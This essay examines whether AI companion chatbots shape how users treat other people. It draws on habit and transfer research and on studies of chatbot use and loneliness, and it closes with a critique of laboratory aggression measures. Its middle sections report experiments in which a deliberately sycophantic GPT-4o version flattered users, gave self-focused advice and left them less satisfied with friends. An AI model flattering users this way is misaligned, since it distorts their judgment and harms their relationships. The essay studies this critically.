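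The observers' ratings matter most for the habit view. A participant might report a change because he has worked hard for one, but his sister can judge only by how he behaves around her. The follow-up also meets the three-month minimum for calling a change durable.

The trial has some weaknesses, however. The waiting group started coaching after a month, so there was no uncoached group to compare with at the end of the coaching or at the follow-up. The evidence that the changes lasted comes only from comparing participants with their own earlier scores. People may sign up when they are unusually unhappy with themselves, and some would have improved anyway. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, a later analysis of the same trial, reports that only 552 participants, or 36%, completed the questionnaire at the end. Those who felt they were changing may have been more likely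 to stay. The observers may also have known what the participants were working on.

The trial also provides little evidence about how people treat each other. According to the paper describing the daily messages, 27% of participants wanted less negative emotion, 26% more conscientiousness and 25% more extraversion. That leaves at most 23% for all other goals, including agreeableness, the trait closest to patience with a sister. The chatbot also combined encouragement with teaching and tasks, so the results do not show how much the encouragement contributed.

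PEACH also differs from a companion in that its tasks were for everyday life, so a participant who wanted to be more outgoing could practise with other people. The habit view requires conduct with a companion to spread from the chat to the outside world, but PEACH's coaching didn't depend on this.

Most importantly, the participants chose the change they wanted. According to the later analysis, simply having a goal to change one's personality can start the change, and people with a goal can look for chances to practise and notice when they slip. A man who uses a companion to become more patient is in a similar position, but a man whose companion rewards jealousy probably never wanted to become jealous and may well resist the change if he notices it. The PEACH results give little reason to expect his personality to change as much as the participants' did.

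## The view that conduct stays where it was rewarded

PEACH's tasks were for everyday life, and a sceptic would say this is why friends and relatives noticed a change. On this view, practice inside an app should change conduct only there, so the man could stay patient with his chatbot for years without his sister noticing any difference in him.

### Learning when a reward is available

Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. At first it presses about as often with the light off as with it on. After enough sessions, it presses fast when the light is on and hardly at all when it is off. Psychologists call this discrimination learning and the light a discriminative stimulus, a signal that a reward is available. Someone who watched the rat only while the light was on would think it pressed the lever all the time.

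The man could learn to treat the chat window as a signal that patience will be rewarded. In the earlier example of contingent reward, the contingency between his patience and the app's reward was 0.6. With his sister, who talks to him the same way however he behaves, it is 0. If he distinguishes between the two settings, he would become patient with the app and behave as before with his sister.

Behaviour rewarded in one setting sometimes spreads to others. Guttman and Kalish (1956) found that pigeons trained to peck a disc of one colour also pecked it when it was lit in other colours, but less as the colour got further from the original. Psychologists call this generalisation, and how far it extends depends on what else the animal has experienced. In an experiment by Jenkins and Harrison (1960), some pigeons earned food while a tone played continuously, and they later pecked about equally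 whatever the tone's pitch. Other pigeons earned food during the tone but none during silence, and they later pecked mostly when the pitch was near the original.

The sceptical case is therefore stronger for someone like the man, who regularly switches between the chatbot and people who respond differently, than for a teenager who spends every evening with a companion and has few other conversations to compare it with.

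A new setting may also weaken a response without abolishing it. *Changes in the Influence of Alcohol-Paired Stimuli on Alcohol Seeking* notes that animals sometimes respond less when researchers test them outside the training setting, which suggests that context partly controls the response. Bouton reports in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that extinction, the weakening of a response that is no longer rewarded, does not erase the response, which can return when the context changes. If the man's patience faded on an app that had stopped rewarding it, it might reappear on another app.

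### Habits cued by places

Research on human habits also supports this view. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) write in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* that people who repeat a rewarded action in a stable context gradually come to associate the context with the action. Eventually the context alone brings the action to mind, whether or not it serves a current goal. Their example is a professor who walks up to a door he has used for years, although he knows it has closed for renovation.

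Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *The Pull of the Past*, tested this by giving people either fresh popcorn or week-old popcorn, which nobody liked much. In a campus cinema, people who rarely ate popcorn at films ate a share of the box that was 30 percentage points smaller when the popcorn was stale. For people with a strong popcorn habit, the difference was only about 10 points and was not statistically significant. In a meeting room, watching music videos, people with the same habit ate 23 points less of the stale popcorn. The habit seemed to override their tastes only in the cinema. However, the researchers recruited the two audiences separately, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

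Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt (2005), in *Changing Circumstances, Disrupting Habits*, questioned 115 students about their everyday habits a month before and a month after a move to a new university. Students with strong exercise habits kept them up if they still exercised in the same kind of place, such as a gym or at home, but not if the place changed. For students with weak habits, the place made little difference. The study measured context in four ways for each activity, but the predicted pattern appeared with only two of the measures for exercise and two for watching television, one of those only marginally. The study also relied on students' reports of their own behaviour.

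When the context changed, students with strong habits began to act on their intentions instead. Those who wanted to exercise at the new university did so more often. This suggests how a companion's influence could extend beyond the app. An automatic habit of patience might operate only in the chat, but if the man came to value patience, as Aristotle thought people do through practice, he could act on that value anywhere.

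Popcorn and exercise are also very different from how people treat each other. The closest example Wood and colleagues give is people who habitually speak loudly in a particular setting. A standard technique for changing unconscious goals about speech volume had no effect on them. This shows that a social habit can persist despite a conflicting goal, but not how far a habit of treating someone well or badly would spread.

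### Honest on one test, dishonest on the next

The classic evidence on moral conduct comes from Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May's *Studies in Deceit* (1928). They gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to lie, to steal coins, and to cheat in class, athletic contests and party games. In one type of test, the children marked their own papers, unaware that the researchers had already copied their answers.

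If honesty were a broad trait, children who were honest on one test would usually have been honest on the others. But the average correlation between one kind of test and another was only about 0.23, which means that one explained about 5% of the variance in the other. The children were much more consistent when the situation was nearly the same. Copying from an answer key on one test correlated at close to 0.8 with copying on a similar test months later. Sceptics expect the same pattern with companions, where conduct could last a long time in one kind of situation but reveal little about conduct in another.

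The situationist philosopher John Doris argued from this and other research in *Lack of Character* (2002) that people have "local" traits, such as honesty when an answer key is within reach, but seldom the broad virtues that Aristotle described. On this view, a companion could give its user a local trait such as patience with chatbots. Gilbert Harman, another situationist, had gone further in 1999. He relied more on later work, such as Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, and suggested that ordinary character traits may not exist at all. If they don't, a companion can't give its user a patient character.

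The psychologist Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that single acts are bad measures of anything. A child may cheat today because he slept badly or because the teacher left the room. Averaging over many occasions cancels out much of this noise, just as a long exam measures knowledge better than one question does. If r is the average correlation between single tests, the standard formula for the correlation between two averages of k comparable tests is:

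R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With Hartshorne and May's r of 0.23 and nine tests, R is 2.07 / 2.84, or about 0.73. Honesty therefore looks like a fairly consistent trait when the tests are averaged, even though the same data suggest no such trait when the tests are taken one at a time. Epstein found this pattern in people's daily records of their feelings and conduct, where one day predicted another poorly but averages over a couple of weeks predicted each other well.

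William Fleeson (2001) added a way to reconcile the two camps. For about two weeks, he had people report several times a day how they were behaving. Each person's behaviour varied a great deal from hour to hour, but their average was very stable. Fleeson therefore treats a trait as a distribution of behaviour. On this view, a patient man is usually patient, though he may sometimes snap.

I think this reply succeeds against Harman, but it is weaker against the sceptical view of companions. Epstein and Fleeson showed that people's averages are stable across their usual mix of situations, and part of the reason may be that the mix is stable. Neither tested for carry-over by changing people's conduct in one situation and checking whether it changed in the rest. Even if the reply is right, conduct on a single occasion remains hard to predict. With the figures above, even a child's average over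 nine tests would correlate at only about 0.41 with his honesty on a tenth, different one.

### The failure of brain training

Brain training research provides the kind of experiment missing from that debate, because researchers train people on one task and then test them on others. Much brain training is meant to improve working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Users might practise remembering sequences of positions on a screen, hoping to get better at reasoning or reading as well.

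The benefits shrink quickly as tasks become less like the exercises. In pooled results from trials with 2,140 older adults, the effect sizes (g, which is d corrected for small samples) were 0.88 on the trained tasks, 0.27 on similar memory tasks and 0.12 on other abilities. *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence*, a meta-analysis of 87 publications, reports gains on other memory tasks straight after training but no improvement on measures of intelligence.

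Some researchers still defend brain training. In Neuroscience News' *Who Benefits From Brain Training and Why?*, the psychologist Aaron Seitz says that people who improve on tasks similar to the ones they practised very likely improve on quite different tasks too. Even if he is right, the small average gain suggests that either few people benefit or most benefit very little. People who improve on everything may also just be trying harder.

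These results may not carry over to companions, because brain training tries to raise an ability, whereas the man already knows how to be patient and only has to do it more often. More importantly, applying them requires deciding whether talking to a sister is a similar task or a distant one. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth argued in 1901 that training transfers to the extent that two tasks share elements, and typing a patient message to a chatbot shares nearly all its elements with typing one to a sister. If the brain-training ratios applied, which is a big assumption, about a third of the effect would reach similar conduct (0.27 / 0.88) and about a seventh would reach distant conduct (0.12 / 0.88). A third could be enough to matter, whether the effect is good or bad.

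### Pretending, and old fears about new media

On the sceptical view, role-players' knowledge that they are pretending is itself a signal of which setting they are in. An actor who plays a murderer every night learns to be convincing on stage. A user who plays a tyrant in a fantasy story with a chatbot is likewise practising a part that nothing at his office prompts him to play. Critics of role-playing have been wrong before. In the 1980s, the group Bothered About Dungeons and Dragons linked that game and similar ones to youth suicide, drug use and Satanism. Waldron writes in *Role-Playing Games and the Christian Right* that these claims were eventually discredited.

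Freethink's essay *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic*, about a lawsuit over a teenager's death, extends the argument to chatbots. It suggests that many of the millions of people who role-play with chatbots act out emotional crises they aren't having.

This argument works for users who are playing a part, but the man talks to the chatbot as himself about his own week, and he enjoys its warm replies. Nina Vasan of Stanford Medicine argues in an interview published by Stanford University (2025) that companions blur fantasy and reality by saying things like "I dream about you", and that this affects young people most because their brains are still developing. That is a plausible reason to expect weaker boundaries in teenagers, but it is not evidence that they treat people differently. The finding, cited by After Babel, that 90% of 1,006 Replika users called their companion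 "human-like" is not evidence of this either, because a reader can say the same of a character in a novel.

A more general reason for doubt, from the Stetson University psychologist Christopher Ferguson, is that people have feared almost every new medium. *Teaching Us to Fear* (Markey and Ferguson, 2017) lists Bibles in everyday languages, the waltz, novels, jazz, radio and television. In the nineteenth century, many people thought women could not tell romantic novels from reality and would abandon their families. Markey and Ferguson attribute the pattern largely to age, because older adults adopt new media more slowly than the young and feel that they are losing control of the culture. They say one warning sign of a moral panic is that alarming claims come before the data. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, sees the same reaction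 in the nearly 100 chatbot safety bills introduced in US states.

The history is a good reason to start with a low estimate of harm and to ask for evidence. It can't replace that evidence, and Ferguson also relies on his own meta-analysis, which found only very small effects of games. A list of panics also tends to leave out the worries that turned out to be right. Even in the first case on this list, Markey and Ferguson concede that the authorities' fear of Bibles in everyday languages was not entirely irrational, because the Protestant Reformation was about to begin. Critcher's *Screen Savers* compared the reactions to film and to video games and found that the moral panic model applied to them only to a limited extent.

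Voinea and Register point out that chatbots, unlike many products, seem able to persuade people through language, which is another reason to think they might break the pattern. Unlike a novel, a chatbot can respond when someone describes an argument with his sister.

### How different are the two settings?

Discrimination learning depends on a signal, and texting a companion is so similar to texting a sister that the signals may be weak. The man does both on the same phone and probably on the same sofa, so if location cues the habit, as it seemed to for the students' exercise, that cue is probably present when he texts his sister too. Carden and Wood (2018) report that people more readily recognise features of their surroundings that they associate with past rewards. For him, those features might include a message bubble or the dots that show someone is typing, both of which he also sees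 when his sister texts.

A sceptic can reply that the man knows which of them is his sister. People can use this kind of knowledge to behave quite differently in similar settings, as when they message a friend and their boss. This is a good reply for conduct he thinks about, but it is less convincing for quick, automatic responses, because the professor also knew that the door had closed. An irritable reply to a text is probably more like walking to the wrong door than like composing an email to the boss.

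So the sceptical view does not imply that nothing carries over. It implies that carry-over should follow the similarity between the two settings, which gives different predictions for a companion that only exchanges text and one that speaks in a human voice:

| | Conduct stays where it was rewarded | Rewarded conduct becomes character |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only companion | Some carry-over to texting people, almost none to phone calls or meetings | Carry-over to texts, calls and meetings |
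| Companion with a human voice | More carry-over to phone calls, little to texts | Carry-over to all three, probably stronger than with text alone |
| Longer use of either | Less carry-over, as the user learns that people respond differently | More carry-over, as the user rehearses the script |

Both views predict that voice companions affect phone calls more than text companions do, so finding this would not help decide between them. A spoken chat with a companion is more like a phone call with a sister than a typed chat is, and hearing a voice may also lead more users to see the chatbot as conscious, which Guingrich and Graziano think increases carry-over.

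Testing reminders would not distinguish the sceptic's explanation from Guingrich and Graziano's either. Psychiatric Times (2026) recommends that chatbots regularly tell users "I'm not human". A sceptic would expect this to reduce carry-over by marking the setting more clearly, and Guingrich and Graziano would expect the same because fewer users would see the chatbot as conscious.

The views differ on whether conduct carries over from one channel to another and whether it strengthens or fades over time. If the man used a text-only companion and became more patient on the phone, and more so in the sixth month than in the first, sceptics would have trouble explaining it. A change that appeared only in his texts and faded as he got used to the app would be hard to explain on the habit view.

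## The view that companions change what users expect of people

The habit view and the sceptical view both concern conduct that a companion has rewarded. On a third view, companions change what users expect of people, and even a companion that approved of everything a user did could have this effect. The man has spent two months of evenings talking to a chatbot without having to explain himself twice or listen in return. His sister talks as she did before, but her stories now seem longer to him. If this view is right, practising patience with the chatbot could leave him less patient with her, the opposite of what the habit view predicts.

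### Higher standards and fewer conversations

A companion could have this effect by raising the standard by which its user judges people. In 1959 the social psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley proposed that people judge a relationship against a "comparison level", which they form from relationships they have had or know about. In its simplest form:

satisfaction = what the relationship provides − comparison level

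Suppose the man rates his sister's understanding 6 out of 10 and has learned to expect a 5 from people, so his satisfaction with her is 6 − 5 = 1. He rates the chatbot's 9 every evening. If those evenings come to make up a quarter of the experience he draws on, the score he expects rises to 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 9 = 6. His satisfaction with his sister then falls to 0, although she understands him as well as before.

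Someone who held everyone to this higher standard would have a new disposition. But by the same arithmetic, the change might not last. After the user deletes the app, all his new experience is with people, so his standard should drift back towards 5. It might stay high if he had begun to avoid people, since he would then have few experiences to correct it.

A companion could also take up time that its user would otherwise spend with people, which researchers call displacement. This can happen even when the user isn't looking for company. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who ask a chatbot for help lose the conversation they would have had with whoever they used to ask, such as a relative who knows a recipe.

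Displacement could change users' dispositions by depriving them of practice with other people. Myra Cheng, who led the study of how readily chatbots approve, told Stanford Report (2026) that "AI makes it really easy to avoid friction with other people", and she worries that people will become worse at handling uncomfortable situations. A man who has avoided arguments for a year may find the next one harder to sit through, and avoid it too. But displacement could also isolate him without changing his disposition. If he rings his sister less, she may ring him less, and he could still be lonelier three months after deleting the app.

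### What people with AI partners report

Some users say their standards have risen. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults in relationships with AI companions, one woman said her companion, which had the persona of a multimillionaire CEO, had "kind of distorted my reality". *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026), on Chinese women who used an AI boyfriend on the app Soul, describes an "ideal partner effect", in which the AI's constant attention made some participants expect more of real partners or care less about dating. However, the AI sometimes forgot who participants were, and some lowered their expectations of it.

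A higher standard may apply to one kind of relationship and not another. In *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), one participant who said that AI outperformed real friends had become less tolerant of those friends, but was also among eight who saw AI relationships as a complement to real-life romance. A higher standard is also not always harmful. A participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* recalled a human ex-partner who "would not listen at all", and she may be better off if she now expects a partner to listen.

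These interviews can't show how common such changes are. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) gives a much milder picture, based on 1,506 posts in a Reddit community for people with AI partners. Only 1.1% explicitly reported replacing human relationships with AI, and 71% mentioned no harms. But people who post about a partner to fellow enthusiasts may have little reason to mention harms, and may not notice a gradual change in themselves.

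### Three weeks of flattery

The most direct test of whether AI companions change what users expect of people is *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants. The researchers first asked 228 people what support they would want from someone close to them or from an AI when discussing a personal problem. People wanted more emotional support (d = 0.77) and more recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64) from humans than from AI, but about the same amount of practical advice.

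Another 391 people then talked to one of two versions of GPT-4o about a problem. The sycophantic version supported the user's views, while the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides. Participants rated the sycophantic version higher on emotional support (d = 0.54) and on recognising their strengths (d = 0.73), but not on practical advice. So it was better at giving the support that people mostly want from each other.

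In the third study, 592 participants each named a person they would normally consult, talked to one of the two versions, and predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18), as the expectation route predicts. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26), which could lead to displacement.

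A prediction made just after a chat may not hold in the real conversation. Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an experiment by the psychologist Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues in which some participants used AI to prepare for a difficult talk they needed to have with someone. Those participants were more likely than the others to have the talk. The chatbot's positive tone did not affect how they rated the real conversation, even if it didn't go like the chat. People who use AI to avoid talking to someone, rather than to prepare for it, might react differently.

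Ibrahim and colleagues then ran a three-week study with 1,364 American adults. They randomly assigned participants to the sycophantic version, the neutral version, a challenging version that questioned their views, or no AI. Participants with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The chatbot kept no memory from one conversation to the next. The main comparisons between the sycophantic and neutral versions came out as follows:

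| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral AI | Size of d |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over AI as advisers | 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with real social contact | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 | 0.20 |
| How much more understood participants felt by people than by AI | 0.13 against 0.56 points | 0.25 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference | 0.03 |
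| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference | 0.08 |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference | 0.01 |

The drop in satisfaction is small (d = 0.20). A randomly chosen user of the neutral version would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic one about 56% of the time. The researchers had also planned satisfaction only as an exploratory measure, not as a test of a main hypothesis. Of their four primary outcomes, only the preference for people over AI as advisers clearly changed. Time spent with others did not differ, which is evidence against displacement, at least over three weeks.

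The study compared two kinds of AI, so the satisfaction result doesn't show whether flattery lowered satisfaction or neutral replies raised it, perhaps by helping participants settle a quarrel. The topics also concerned actions that may have been unwise, where flattery was most likely to matter. The study ended when the conversations did, so it can't show whether any of the differences lasted.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that participants became less satisfied with their friends because the AI came so close to matching the people in their lives. The gap between how understood participants felt by people and by AI accounted for 41% of the effect, while feeling understood by the AI did not account for it on its own. This is weaker evidence that companions change what users expect of people than it seems. The gap partly measures how well participants' friends understand them, and people whose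 friends don't understand them are probably less satisfied with those friends regardless of AI. The sycophantic version narrowed the gap mainly by making participants feel more understood by AI. Multiplying the AI's effect on the gap by the gap's association with satisfaction can therefore produce an apparent effect even if feeling understood by AI has no influence on satisfaction with friends.

Participants' dealings with people may also have actually got worse. The sycophantic version gave more self-focused and less prosocial advice, and its users reported stronger intentions to act on the chatbot's advice than users of the other versions did. A man who refuses to help a friend because a chatbot told him he was right may find the friend colder the next week, and so be less satisfied with the friendship without having raised his standards. This explanation fits Cheng and colleagues' finding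 that a single sycophantic conversation made people less willing to repair a conflict.

People may well choose flattery when they can. In the last of the five studies, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

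### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues tested displacement by taking AI away. They recruited 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the main services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. The 14-day group also had more contact with people in person (0.18), and the difference between the groups in how many people they dealt with each day grew over the fortnight. The difference in average time spent socialising also grew, but the overall increase was not significant (0.13). Satisfaction with social contact improved by 0.14, which was not quite significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. Two weeks after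 everyone could use AI again, the 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16.

Most of this use had little to do with companionship. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of participants, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Higher expectations of friends are therefore an unlikely explanation. A more plausible one is that AI had replaced small everyday exchanges with people, and some participants described asking family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. But such accounts made up only 7.7% of the written responses, and 42.3% reported little or no change in their social lives.

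People who had had an account for longer benefited more from stopping, but heavier users did not. This suggests that AI doesn't displace people simply by using up time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more deeply embedded in people's routines over the years. Whether someone has stopped turning to other people may matter more than how much time they spend with a chatbot.

The experiment also has a problem with uneven dropout. By the end of the three-week survey period, 14% of the 14-day group had dropped out, compared with 26% of the one-day group. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but if lonelier people were more likely to leave one group than the other, the remaining groups would differ even if AI had no effect. Pay may have contributed to the uneven dropout, since people who abstained for two weeks earned an $80 bonus and those who abstained for a day earned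 $5.71. Participants also knew what they had given up, which could have influenced their answers and how hard they tried to see people.

The follow-up result also doesn't quite show that the benefit survived a return to normal use, because the 14-day group still reported using AI less than the one-day group. However, records from the participants who shared them showed no significant difference in use.

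Studies that give people a chatbot have produced less consistent results. A four-week trial by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, found no significant effects of the type of chatbot or conversation on loneliness or socialising. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes research by De Freitas and colleagues in which AI companions reduced loneliness about as much as interacting with a person. But in a trial described by the Association for Psychological Science, students who talked to a randomly chosen student became less lonely than those who talked to a supportive chatbot, which did no better than writing a journal. A chatbot could comfort people who would otherwise be alone and still leave them lonelier if it replaced their friends.

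### Following companion users over time

The Gallup researchers' warning about cause and effect applies to all studies that only observe companion users. Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots rather than result from using them (reverse causation).

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users once. Those who mainly used it for companionship reported lower well-being, but more intensive use overall was associated with higher well-being. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship, which is consistent with reverse causation, and the researchers say their data can't establish cause.

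Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that intense use among people with small social networks was associated with poor well-being, but the survey does not support this. In the paper's model, intensive use was linked to higher well-being, and the link was stronger for people with smaller networks. The companionship result is more worrying, and it did not depend on network size.

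Following the same people over time lets researchers check which change comes first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed people every four months for a year. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. Reverse causation, in which isolation leads to chatbot use, therefore probably explains some of the link between the two but may not explain all of it. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, notes that only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. Folk and Dunn accounted for major events such as break-ups, but something they didn't ask about, such as a falling-out with a friend, could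 have increased both chatbot use and isolation.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a second year-long study, lost even more people. The researchers surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Many of the others had left the recruitment platform. People who were happier or used chatbots more intensively at the start were less likely to answer the second survey. If the heavy users who dropped out were mostly the happy ones, the remaining sample would make heavy use look worse than it is. The researchers adjusted for this statistically but acknowledge that some bias could remain.

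Among those who returned, heavier chatbot users spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. This fits the idea that chatbots displace time with people, but the researchers measured in-person time only at the second survey, so there is no way to tell from this study whether it fell. People with few chances to meet others may instead use chatbots more. The indirect link between chatbot use and well-being through in-person time is also weak. Multiplying the two associations (about −0.17 and 0.14) gives roughly −0.02, so one standard deviation more chatbot use goes with well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower. Chatbot use at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later.

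The 108 participants who had stopped using chatbots by then may be the most informative about durability. The researchers coded their use as zero and analysed them with everyone else. Comparing their social lives before and after they stopped would have been more useful here, though people may quit because their lives have already improved.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, compared the Reddit posts of 1,984 Replika users in the year before and the year after each user first posted in a Replika community. They matched these users with people who had written in similar ways beforehand but had posted about other chatbots, voice assistants, or no AI at all. Language that a classifier labelled as lonely increased more among Replika users than in any of the three comparison groups.

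Matching on earlier posts can't rule out a change in someone's life when he joined. Replika users' grief-related language also rose relative to two of the groups, and one interviewee had modelled a chatbot on a late partner. A bereavement could have caused both the loneliness and the interest in Replika. Some of the distress may also have been about the app itself, which upset many people by removing erotic role-play in February 2023, a month into the period from which the researchers drew their users. Users may have started using the app before they first posted in a community, and some may post only when something has gone wrong.

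### Whether loneliness and satisfaction are dispositions

Loneliness is the feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants. It can be a disposition, since some people feel lonely in almost any company. But a sociable man who moves to a city where he knows nobody is also lonely, and will probably feel better once he makes friends. Even loneliness that lasts for years may be due to unchanged circumstances rather than a disposition.

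The evidence suggests that chatbots affect people's more changeable feelings. Folk and Dunn found that chatbot use predicted later isolation on a single question about recent feelings, but did not significantly predict a decline on a broader, more stable measure of social connection. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that she wouldn't expect chatbot use "to reshape our whole self-image". The broader measure is closer to a disposition, although a small effect on it could have gone undetected.

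Zhao and colleagues' results suggest the same. Participants were seeing more people within two weeks of losing access to AI. If AI had made them lastingly less inclined to seek people out, they should have kept avoiding people for a while. The growing difference between the groups could reflect a slower recovery from some deeper change, and people who use AI for company may recover less easily than people who use it for work. Still, the simplest explanation is that participants needed help or conversation and got it from whoever was available.

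Satisfaction with recent social contact is an evaluation, so it is an attitude rather than a disposition. The standard people use to make that evaluation could be a disposition, but none of these studies measured it separately from how well participants' friends were treating them. The preference for AI over people as advisers is somewhat closer to a disposition, because it is a tendency to act in a certain way whenever a problem comes up. However, Ibrahim and colleagues measured it while participants were still using the chatbot, and people can prefer a convenient adviser they still have without any change of character. The expectation view would have much stronger support if the man found even new acquaintances slow to understand him three months after deleting the app.

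## How game researchers measured aggression

All three views are about how a user treats other people, so testing them requires a way to measure that treatment. Researchers who study violent games have had the same problem for decades. They want to know whether the games give players a more aggressive disposition, but their experiments usually record only what a player does in a laboratory a few minutes after the game ends. Critics doubt that this behaviour is aggression, let alone evidence of an aggressive disposition.

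### Noise blasts, hot sauce and unfinished words

The most widely used test is the competitive reaction time task. Suppose a student has just played a shooting game for 15 minutes, and an experimenter tells her she will now compete with another student to see who reacts faster. *Toward a More Valid Assessment of Behavioral Aggression* (Lobbestael, Emmerling and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical version. A rectangle on her screen turns from yellow to red, and she has to click it before her opponent does. Before each round, she sets two sliders from 0 to 10, one for the loudness and one for the length of a burst of static that he will hear through headphones if he loses. The top settings are 100 decibels and five seconds. When she loses, she hears the noise he has chosen.

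The student's supposed opponent is a computer that follows a fixed list of wins, losses and noises. For the first six of the 30 rounds, the opponent's noise is set to silence. In the seventh, the student loses and hears a fairly loud blast, and from then on she can retaliate. The researchers treat louder and longer blasts from her as a sign of greater aggression.

*A Conceptual Review of Lab-Based Aggression Paradigms* (McCarthy and Elson, 2018) describes several alternatives. In the hot sauce task, the student is told that someone dislikes spicy food and will have to eat all the sauce she pours. More sauce, or hotter sauce, counts as more aggression. This removes the competition, but she may doubt that anyone will really have to eat it all.

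Word completion measures thoughts instead of behaviour. A student fills in the gaps in word fragments such as KI_ _, and researchers count how often she writes a word like "kill" rather than "kiss". Someone who has just spent 15 minutes killing video game characters may write "kill" only because the idea is fresh in her mind.

Researchers also commonly use a questionnaire in which people rate how well statements such as "I have trouble controlling my temper" describe them. This comes closer to measuring a disposition, because the answers draw on years of experience. But that makes it a poor outcome measure for a short experiment, since playing a game can't change how often a participant lost her temper last year. People also tend to describe themselves as nicer than they are.

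### One set of noise blasts, many scores

The noise task produces up to 60 numbers per person, which researchers have to turn into a score. Lobbestael and colleagues report that Elson found 157 ways of doing this in 130 publications. Most of these methods appeared only once. Some of the differences between them are trivial, such as averaging over 25 rounds instead of 30, but others could easily change a result.

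Here is an invented example with five rounds. Anna has played a violent game and Ben a puzzle game:

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, loudness | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Anna, length | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Ben, loudness | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Ben, length | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Researchers have published studies using each of these six kinds of score:

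| Score | Anna | Ben | More aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loudness | 5 | 6 | Ben |
| Average length | 4.4 | 5 | Ben |
| Loudness in the first round | 2 | 6 | Ben |
| Average loudness × average length | 22 | 30 | Ben |
| Average of loudness × length in each round | 34.4 | 30 | Anna |
| Number of rounds with loudness of 8 or more | 2 | 0 | Anna |

Even the two scores that multiply loudness by length can lead to different conclusions. Anna's two loudest blasts were also her longest, and multiplying within each round gives such blasts extra weight. If everyone who played the violent game behaved like Anna and everyone who played the puzzle game behaved like Ben, a researcher could conclude that violent games make people more aggressive or less aggressive, depending on which score they used.

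*Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior* (Elson, Mohseni and colleagues, 2014) applied up to 13 published scoring methods to each of three experiments. In one, 84 people played a modified shooting game for 12 minutes. Some had a grenade launcher and saw gory deaths, while others had a toy gun that fired tennis balls. Those who played the violent version set the loudness to 8 or more much more often, a difference that converts to a d of about 0.9. But they also chose the quietest settings, from 1 to 3, more often (d of about 0.7), which on its own would suggest that the violence had made them gentler. The two differences largely cancelled out, so average loudness did not differ significantly (d of about 0.4). In the first round, the two groups chose almost the same loudness.

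The other two experiments gave less dramatic results. In a study of 214 people who played a role-playing game, violence had no significant effect on any of the 13 scores. In a study of a football game, losing had a significant effect on one of six scores.

If 13 scores were independent and the game had no effect, the chance that at least one would be significant at the usual 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. The real figure is lower because the scores overlap, but a researcher who can choose among them after seeing the data will still find false effects more than 5% of the time. Elson and colleagues believe researchers made most changes to the task in good faith, but they also note that Anderson and Dill (2000) found a significant difference on only one of four scores and still wrote of a "convergence of findings".

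*The competitive reaction time task* (2019) defends the flexibility, arguing that it lets researchers test a wide range of hypotheses. A study of retaliation does need different rounds from a study of unprovoked aggression. *Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms* (2019) reports that the task's links with personality traits vary only slightly with the scoring method. That is reassuring for research on traits, but it doesn't show that experimental results are equally stable. The shooting game seems to have pushed people towards both extremes, and scores that treat extremes differently will measure such a change differently, even if they identify the same people as generally aggressive.

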